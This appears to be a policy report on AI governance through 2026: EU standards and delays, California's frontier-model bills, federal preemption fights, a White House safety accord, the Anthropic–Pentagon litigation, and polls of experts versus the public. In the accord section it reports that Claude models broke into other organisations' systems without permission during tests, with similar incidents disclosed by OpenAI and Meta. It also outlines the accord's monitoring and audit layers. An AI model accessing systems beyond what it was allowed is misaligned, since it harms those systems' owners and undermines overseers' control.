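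By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Critics thought the code conceded too much to the companies. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* accused the industry of confusing weak regulation with innovation, and quoted Mensch's view that Europe's main problem is a fragmented market and slow adoption of AI.

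Safety researchers got most of what they wanted from the code, and groups concerned with discrimination got the least. Developers got a short list of risks they must assess but failed to stop outside testing. Signing the code also gives them less legal protection than following a technical standard would. The European Parliament's research service points out that only standards create a legal presumption that a company complies. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

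### Turning legal duties into technical standards

Rules for high-risk systems depend much more on standards. For example, the Act requires any risk remaining after precautions to be "acceptable", without specifying how much risk that is. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are the national standards organisations of European countries, to work out such details. They had already set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* says that Denmark's standards body runs the committee's secretariat.

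National bodies nominate experts, who draft the standards in working groups. Anyone may comment on a finished draft during a public enquiry. The Commission then checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities presume that a company following the standard complies with the duties it covers. The Parliament or a national government can still object.

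Article 10 of the Act, which requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, shows how much the experts decide. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, James Davenport, who leads the working group concerned, sets out how one standard would turn this requirement into steps, with sections on assessing bias in datasets, reducing it in raw data and labels, and limiting the effects of whatever remains. His outline has the words "help welcomed" beside the section on how to measure bias. Different measures of bias can give different answers about the same hiring program, so whoever chooses the measure has a large say in what counts as discrimination.

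Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in the work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could complete every required step and still sell a harmful system. Sebastian Hallensleben, the committee's chair, agreed that standards describing a process make it harder to enforce an outcome.

### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish the names of JTC 21's experts. For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory searched online, mainly on LinkedIn, and found 143 people who said they were involved. Of these, 54 represented corporations, 24 consultancies, 23 universities and think tanks, and 13 civil society. The other 29 fit none of these groups. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the committee, and Huawei had four representatives, while most European companies had one.

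Corporate Europe Observatory grouped corporations and consultancies together as business and concluded that business held 55 percent of the places. Corporations alone accounted for 38 percent of the 143 experts it counted. The ITU says the committee has more than 300 experts, so the count covers less than half of them. It may also overrepresent consultants if they are more likely than civil servants to advertise their role online. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both results could be right if many consultants called themselves independents.

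The Commission's own statements are harder to reconcile. In January 2025 it told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority. It later cited the questionnaire in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* dates that reply to 12 February 2026. The committee's membership may have changed between the two statements, but the Commission also admitted that it held no official statistics and could not see the experts' employers on the committee's internal platform.

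Headcounts also don't show how large companies use their seats. A multinational can join the national standards body in every country where it has an office. One expert described hearing people from seven countries voice similar opinions, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". In the earlier calculation about advisers, these seven would count for little more than one. Shrishak added that drafting often begins with an empty page, so a company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the first draft.

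The European Commission defends industry's central role by arguing that writing specifications takes specialised technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the result. It pays consumer, environmental and trade union groups to take part in standards work of all kinds, including an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer group ANEC. A small-business association leads the working group on risk management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads one on inclusiveness. Seven Commission officials attend as observers. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their scope and level of detail.

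Hallensleben said global companies wanted European standards to stay close to international ones so that they would not have to follow two sets. They did not get their way in at least one case. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on managing AI, and rejected it for one of the Act's main duties because its concept of "risk" differed from the Act's. JTC 21 wrote a European standard instead, which was published in October 2026 and was the first harmonised standard for the Act.

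It is much harder to trace who shaped each clause. The committee's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else attended, and the Commission refuses to release minutes and contributions, saying this would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who ruled on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews standards properly before approving them. Two days later, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) publicised her request for more openness. Her requests were only suggestions, and the experts' employers remain secret.

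### The delay and what came with it

JTC 21 missed its first deadline in April 2025 and its second that August. On 3 July, more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. A Commission spokesperson replied the next day that there would be no pause. On 19 November, the Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed a pause for high-risk systems.

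The Parliament approved the final version by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and came into force three days later, although some of the duties it amends don't apply yet. The ban on AI tools for making sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026.

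| Subject | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Delay until standards are ready, at latest to December 2027 | Delay from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Delay until standards are ready, at latest to August 2028 | Delay from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |
| Staff training in AI | Governments encourage it | Companies must take measures to support it |
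| Systems in sensitive areas that a company judges not to be high-risk | No registration | Shorter registration |
| Machinery | Covered by the Act | Mostly left to machinery law |
| Sexual images made without consent | No new ban | Banned |

The preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the official reasons for the changes: standards were late, countries had been slow to set up authorities and inspection systems, and compliance had become more burdensome than expected. This explanation fits the scope of the delay, which covers the high-risk rules that depend on standards but not the general-purpose rules. The executives had asked for a longer pause covering both.

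But late standards don't fully explain why the Commission changed its mind. It already knew about the first missed deadline when it ruled out a pause in July. The Act also allowed it to write its own "common specifications" if standards were late, but it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so. The Commission therefore chose to delay, and company pressure may have made that choice more attractive. There is no published evidence that company experts held the standards back on purpose, but the minutes that might settle the question are confidential.

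The law also makes changes that have little to do with standards, such as giving medium-sized companies some of the concessions that the Act reserved for small ones and relaxing the duty to train staff. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals with technology companies' lobbying positions and finds signs of the companies' influence. The comparison would be stronger if it showed requests that only technology companies had made, because many European manufacturers also wanted lighter rules and the Commission had made competitiveness a priority.

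Legislators then restored some duties on companies and added the ban on sexual images, which suited rights groups, but they also exempted makers of machinery from most of the Act. A disagreement over which product laws to cover held up the deal in the spring, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, so one side probably had to win the exemption in negotiation. Job applicants and others whom high-risk systems may treat unfairly have to wait another 16 months for the Act's main protections.

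Some supporters of lighter regulation are also disappointed. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels has only gained time, because the demands on high-risk systems remain excessive. The law also gives the AI Office the new job of supervising most AI products built by the maker of the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT. The preamble asks the Commission to give the Office enough permanent technical staff. Without them, the Office could legally question a lab's account of its own model but would still need outside evaluators to help it decide what to ask.

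## US decisions traced: state laws, federal limits on them and the White House accord

American regulators lack anything like the AI Office's power to question a lab about its own model. California came closest to granting such power in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Over the next two years, California, Congress, the White House and the courts fought over who should set the rules for AI. Companies often took opposing sides in these fights, winning some and losing others.

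### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 came from outside the industry. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Three groups sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped draft it and campaigned for it: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power.

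OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered his company, xAI.

Anthropic's part in changing the bill is unusually easy to trace. In July 2024 it wrote to ask Wiener to drop a proposed state agency and limit the attorney general's power to sue before any harm happened. In August Wiener removed the agency, narrowed the power to sue and publicly credited Anthropic's suggestions. Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. With Wiener's acknowledgement, this sequence is strong evidence that Anthropic helped weaken the bill.

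Newsom wrote in his message vetoing SB 1047 that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting. But a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold, so something else about SB 1047 probably mattered more to him.

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to lead a working group on frontier AI. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford had published an article against SB 1047, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up, World Labs. Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley had spent two decades at Microsoft. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, ran the Carnegie Endowment, which also employed some of the people who wrote *Trust but Verify*.

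The group's final report, in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and accept outside evaluation, although these ties alone would have led an investigator to predict a report against regulation. Wiener then rewrote SB 53 along the lines of the recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

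| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 arithmetic operations and $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers earning over $500 million a year |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent mass deaths or damage of $500 million or more | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
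| Shutting a model down | Developer must be able to do it | No requirement |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Largest fines | A share of the cost of training, if the violation causes harm | $1 million per violation |

Wiener's July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030. The working group favoured outside evaluation, but technology companies had long resisted compulsory audits, and legislators deleted the requirement in September. The companies got their way over the experts, as capture theory predicts. Legislators may have wanted to avoid another veto, but in that case the companies' influence would have worked through the governor.

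The labs disagreed about SB 53 too. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI wanted California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government.

### The attempt to stop the states

Many companies wanted a single federal law that would preempt, or override, state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a tax and spending bill. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were pressing the Senate to do the same. Amodei argued in the *New York Times* that a ten-year ban was far too blunt.

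Forty state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors, unions, children's groups and musicians objected to the ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law to protect singers from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with Senator Ted Cruz but abandoned it a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

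The vote overstates the opposition to the ban. Even Cruz, who had championed it, voted to remove it after the compromise collapsed, because keeping it might have endangered the whole bill. But the companies and the White House wanted the ban and could not get enough votes for it. Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill and failed.

Trump then acted without Congress by issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept those laws. He also asked David Sacks and the White House science adviser to draft a federal law that would leave some state powers alone, including those over child safety. Children's groups had helped defeat the ban in July, so this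 exception looks like a concession to them.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. The White House (2026) followed its order with a *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which was still a proposal in July. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published their own draft bill on 4 June. It would stop states from regulating AI development for three years and, in exchange, require OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to undergo audits twice a year.

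Unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Still, supporters of preemption were now offering compulsory audits in exchange for three years of it, after seeking ten years in 2025 and offering almost nothing in return.

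As of December 2026, there is no broad federal AI law, and SB 53 is still in force. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* describes Colorado as the test case in the courts. The December 2025 order had singled out Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections, though the Democratic Congress that takes office in January could pass a federal standard with stronger oversight.

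### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 takes its name from the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The signatories, besides Trump, were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of controls and audits:

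1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
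4. An independent committee of the company's own board, which receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The clause about models breaking into systems responds to recent events. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. The signatories therefore knew the problem well, but outsiders had learned most of what they knew about it from these same companies.

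The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that companies should police themselves. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) points out that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Trump also spoke of a board that would oversee AI safety, but the only board mentioned in the accord's text is the company's own.

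The third layer required little of the companies furthest ahead. METR was already working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's embedded assessors followed in November. The accord could matter more for Meta or xAI if either lacked a comparable arrangement, but it has no penalty for a company that never sets one up.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, nor did any evaluator, union, consumer group or state government. OpenAI sent Brockman while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was presenting new products in San Francisco. The six companies that signed agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which would give them a head start in deciding what counts as good practice.

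The signatories already disagree about what they signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text allows both readings because it concedes that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering this. However, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Two months later, a federal standard was still only a possibility for the next Congress.

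### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Four days before Amodei signed the accord, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its systems as a supply chain risk. The dispute is the best available test of whether a lab can use its knowledge of its own model to win an argument with a government that wants to use the model.

Anthropic and the Pentagon got on well for most of 2025. The record in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) shows that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed work on foreign intelligence and offensive hacking but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic couldn't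 monitor or stop the Pentagon's use of Claude.

That autumn the Pentagon asked for a new term that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei explained by email that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. He said his proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of its models and did not question the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

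Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to an account that the government did not dispute, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept the new term. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, treating Claude as a danger to national security, or treat Claude as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply it without restrictions.

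Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in a memo to staff that later leaked.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws.

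| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 defence procurement law | A 2018 law on supply-chain security for federal agencies |
| Who creates the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
| Anthropic's control over Claude | None once the model is in use | Shapes each new version through training |
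| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish criticism, in breach of the First Amendment | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon |

Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo written after Trump and Hegseth had made their announcements. She noted that two days after writing the memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". Government agencies were also discussing with Anthropic that spring how to use Mythos. Lin thought officials would not have done either of these things if they had truly feared sabotage.

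The D.C. Circuit appeals court decided 2 to 1 that sincere motives were irrelevant. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that a company that shapes a model's behaviour through training could withhold something the military needs. The majority also said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The rulings therefore differ more on why the Pentagon acted than on the law.

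The majority's argument makes a lab's technical control a reason to exclude the lab. But every lab trains its models, and according to Lin, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Only trust was left to set Anthropic apart. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing Judge Neomi Rao had called AI "a fundamental black box", a description that would apply equally to a model from OpenAI.

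Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the 2018 law was about deceptive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and becoming a security threat.

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists fifteen outside briefs supporting Anthropic and one supporting the government. Retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union, and employees of OpenAI and Google supported the company.

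A few of Anthropic's supporters in the case had ties to the company. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the Omidyar Network, which owns Anthropic shares, and two think tanks that Coefficient Giving has funded. Trade groups had a different reason to join, since the Pentagon could use the same power against their other members. One of them, CCIA, whose European branch had fought compulsory outside testing, objected to the ruling the day it was issued, according to Jones (2026) in *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute*.

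On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

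Anthropic has so far kept its two restrictions but lost the Pentagon as a customer. It could refuse to sell Claude on the Pentagon's terms, and a court protected it from some of the punishment for refusing. But its expert judgment that the model was unready did not persuade the officials who had asked for the model.

### Did the companies write their own rules?

Eight days before the accord, Timothy Carney (2026) published *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, which rejects "regulatory capture", the usual term for industry influence. The term implies that regulation was independent at first, but Carney thinks big business created the AI rules.

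The accord fits this description well, because the companies promised to do what some of them were already doing, under auditors they would choose. The June 2026 order also changed in the companies' favor. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, aides cut the review period but changed little else of substance in the text Trump had rejected in May. This suggests that the cut was the objectors' main gain, but it doesn't identify who asked for it.

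SB 53 fits Carney's account less well. Anthropic helped to weaken SB 1047, and companies escaped compulsory audits, but safety groups began the effort and most of the large companies fought it. The law still requires companies to publish safety plans that they would prefer to be able to change quietly. The account fails altogether on preemption, because some of the richest companies in the world asked Congress to block state laws and lost, even with the president's support. In the Pentagon dispute, a company tried to set the terms for its own product, and the Pentagon drove it out.

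These decisions support a more limited version of Carney's argument, that companies had the most control where the rules were voluntary and few other people were involved.

### Did fear produce rules that suit one lab?

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation and said state laws were hurting start-ups.

He had some evidence. Groups worried about catastrophe sponsored SB 1047, Anthropic came to support it, and the company endorsed SB 53 when other labs were asking for exceptions. SB 53 also changes little for Anthropic, because the company already published a safety policy of the kind the law requires.

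But Anthropic's documented changes to SB 1047 made the bill less strict, which the company would have had little reason to do if it wanted to burden competitors. SB 53 also spares nearly all start-ups from its main duties, so it mainly burdens Anthropic and a few equally rich rivals. The ban on state laws failed because governors wanted to keep their powers and Blackburn wanted to protect musicians and children, not because of fear of rogue AI. Many of their allies had no interest in catastrophic risk. Anthropic is also unlikely to have captured the federal government, since it spent 2026 in court against it.

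### Did the government choose its favourites?

Just Security's essay on the "chokepoint state" treats access to models and markets as something the White House can grant or withhold. The Pentagon dispute is the strongest evidence for this. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance", and in a leaked memo Amodei blamed the dispute on the company's failure to support Trump.

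Anthropic may have lost its contract for a less political reason. In January, before the final confrontation, Hegseth had ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts include the "any lawful use" term, and any buyer may turn down a supplier that rejects its terms. This doesn't explain an order to housing and veterans' agencies to stop using Claude, or a ban on military contractors buying it for unrelated work.

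Favouritism also fails to explain why Amodei signed the same accord as his competitors at the White House in September. A better explanation is that officials use their power over all the labs to get cooperation, as Henderson's dissent implies, and punish the ones that refuse. If so, the labs that signed the Pentagon's terms can expect the same treatment the first time they say no.

Neither version explains much about California, where the governor vetoed one bill and signed a milder one without clearly favouring any lab.

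### Capture as a political accusation

Almost everyone in these disputes accused an opponent of serving a hidden interest. Opponents of SB 1047 said it would entrench the largest labs, although most of those labs opposed it. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said OpenAI had subpoenaed him for the group's messages about SB 53. OpenAI replied that it wanted to know who funded its critics because it suspected Musk, who was suing the company. Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode.

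Hegseth said Anthropic wanted "to seize veto power" over military operations. Lin found no evidence that the company had asked for any role beyond its usage policy. Michael, however, said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Hegseth exaggerated, but his worry was not absurd, because if Michael is right, the military would have needed a company's permission in the middle of an operation.

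These accusations are hard to assess partly because each can serve the accuser and still be true. Yackee's finding that winners and losers apply the word "capture" differently suggests asking whether the accuser would object if an ally did the same thing. Sacks complained about a lab that helped to shape a state law, and a year later he praised an accord that the labs were free to carry out as they liked.

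### When broad coalitions won

The Senate vote of July 2025 was the labs' clearest defeat, although one lab was on the winning side. The question was whether states should be able to pass AI laws at all, and nobody needed access to an unreleased model to have an informed opinion about that. Attorneys general knew which frauds and harms to children they were prosecuting, and musicians knew what they could lose if their voices were imitated. Critics of epistemic centralization tend to overlook this advantage of the winning coalition.

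Outsiders did worse on details. SB 53 lost its audit clause in the last weeks of the session, when only people following the bill closely were likely to notice. Nobody outside the White House and six companies could vote on the accord's third layer or say who should count as an independent auditor. In the D.C. Circuit, where judges had to interpret a single verb in a procurement law, Anthropic lost despite having fifteen briefs on its side and only one against it.

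## Whose priorities are missing: surveys, country counts and trials of wider participation

Most people can't make themselves heard in Washington the way the governors, attorneys general and musicians who helped defeat the federal ban on state AI laws did. The main way to learn what most people want is therefore to ask them. Polls are most useful when the public and specialists answer the same questions, because officials can then see which priorities they would miss by listening only to specialists.

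### The same questions for experts and the public

The largest such comparison is *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. It recruited the adults through random sampling of home addresses and weighted their answers to match the population. The experts lived in the United States and had written papers for, or spoken at, at least one of 21 AI conferences. Their answers represent only the experts who replied.

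| View | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the United States over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will be good for how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Extremely or very concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
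| Extremely or very concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 55% | 57% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |
| More worried about too little regulation than too much | About 60% | 56% |

Experts and the public disagree about how much good AI will do but largely agree about what could go wrong. Their views on bias, false information and the need for regulation are roughly the same, which seriously weakens the claim that experts displace public priorities in general. On jobs, however, an official who asked only the experts would have been badly misled about what worries people.

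Among the experts, 63 percent of men expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36 percent of women. Since the overall share was 56 percent, about three-quarters of the experts must have been men. With equal numbers of men and women, the share would have been about 50 percent, still nearly three times the public's 17 percent. Recruiting more women into AI would therefore close only a small part of the gap between experts and the public.

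Experts' employers make more difference to their answers when the subject is the companies themselves. Among experts at universities, 60 percent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, almost exactly the same as the public, compared with 39 percent of experts in private business. Officials who consult academics will therefore hear an opinion of AI companies closer to the public's than officials who consult the industry will. But Pew's experts aren't the people officials usually consult. Most researchers who write conference papers never meet a senator, and Pew had too few experts from government and non-profits to report their views separately.

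A smaller survey casts some doubt on the idea that experts are optimistic about AI. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared 2025 responses from 76 academics and industry practitioners with those from 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe. It found that 51 percent of the practitioners and 77 percent of the public expected AI's long-term effect on society to be negative.

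The public half of that sample was probably unusually hostile to AI. Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media and a website where people exchange survey answers. When Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 randomly recruited Americans in February 2026, only 40 percent thought AI would be worse for society (The Next Web, 2026). Some of the difference may come from nationality or wording, but people who volunteer for a survey about AI often have strong feelings about it.

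Loakman and Lin also asked whether companies should be able to train models on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent, a question Pew's comparison left out. Only 4 percent of the public agreed, compared with 31 percent of practitioners. Practitioners stand to gain from cheap data, so it is hard to tell whether their answers reflect expertise or self-interest. Even so, 64 percent of them sided with the public.

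### Jobs

Worry about jobs has grown since Pew's comparison. In June 2026, 71 percent of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 64 percent two years earlier, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, a survey of 3,488 people. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61 to 73 percent. The experts' 39 percent dates from 2024, and comparing it with the new figure would be unfair because experts may have become more pessimistic too.

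The public generally expects slower progress in AI than experts do but greater job losses, so people's fear for their jobs doesn't seem to come from overestimating the technology. Stanford HAI describes a Forecasting Research Institute panel that asked experts and the public for 68 forecasts about AI. In forecasts of what AI will be able to do, the two groups agreed only 9 percent of the time. When they disagreed, the public expected slower progress in 71 percent of cases.

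The groups also want different remedies. Karger and Kuusela (2026) found that experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining. The public supported those measures but also wanted a job guarantee and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). The samples, reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, were 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasts, and 401 members of the public, surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026.

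Retraining helps only if there are other jobs to train for, and the experts disagreed about that. Karger and Kuusela traced most of the disagreement to different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how soon it would arrive. Economists may have good reasons to doubt a job guarantee, such as its cost, but a worker who can't tell which economist is right might sensibly want insurance against the worst case. A government advised only by economists would hear much more about retraining than about such insurance.

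Jobs are the clearest case in these polls of a public priority missing from the June 2026 executive order, which includes tests of hacking ability. AP-NORC, a research centre, polled 2,140 adults in late September, and about eight in ten said the government should make protecting workers a high priority in its approach to AI (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers.

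### Extreme risk and the pace of development

Many Americans and AI researchers take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously, though critics of the AI safety community often describe it as the preoccupation of a small group. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

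These questions differ too much for their results to be compared directly, and people can tell a pollster they are "somewhat concerned" without much conviction. Still, the answers make it hard to argue that safety researchers imposed a worry that other people didn't share. But the public's emphasis differs from the researchers'. When a Quinnipiac University poll asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own.

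Survey questions are more informative when they mention a trade-off. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent would not. Given four options for what companies should do, 30 percent chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent chose slowing down.

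Other polls also find concern about the pace of AI development, but the level varies. Labow reports that 64 percent of adults, including 54 percent of Republicans, think AI is developing too quickly. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) covers a poll in which half of voters said so. Only 8 percent of adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted AI to develop faster, so the lower figure is a poor reason to play down the concern.

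### Data centres

Data centres are the part of the AI industry that people can see from the road, and opinion about them is less one-sided than November's ballot results suggest. Pew Research Center asked 8,512 adults about them in January 2026. SSRS, a survey company, published the results:

| Effect of data centres on | Mostly good | Mostly bad |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | 4% | 39% |
| Home energy costs | 6% | 38% |
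| Quality of life nearby | 6% | 30% |
| Local jobs | 25% | 15% |
| Local tax revenue | 23% | 12% |

More than half of the respondents gave neither answer on any of these subjects. People had clearer views about data centres near them. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adults in February and March found that 49 percent opposed new data centres in their area and 21 percent supported them.

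None of these surveys asked AI experts the same questions. The closest comparison is in Pew's 2024 data, where 36 percent of experts and 20 percent of the public thought AI would be good for the environment. Knowing how to train models is little help in judging how a data centre will affect a town's water supply or electricity bills. Engineers at the local utility would know more, and people living nearby might too.

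### Regulation, and who should do it

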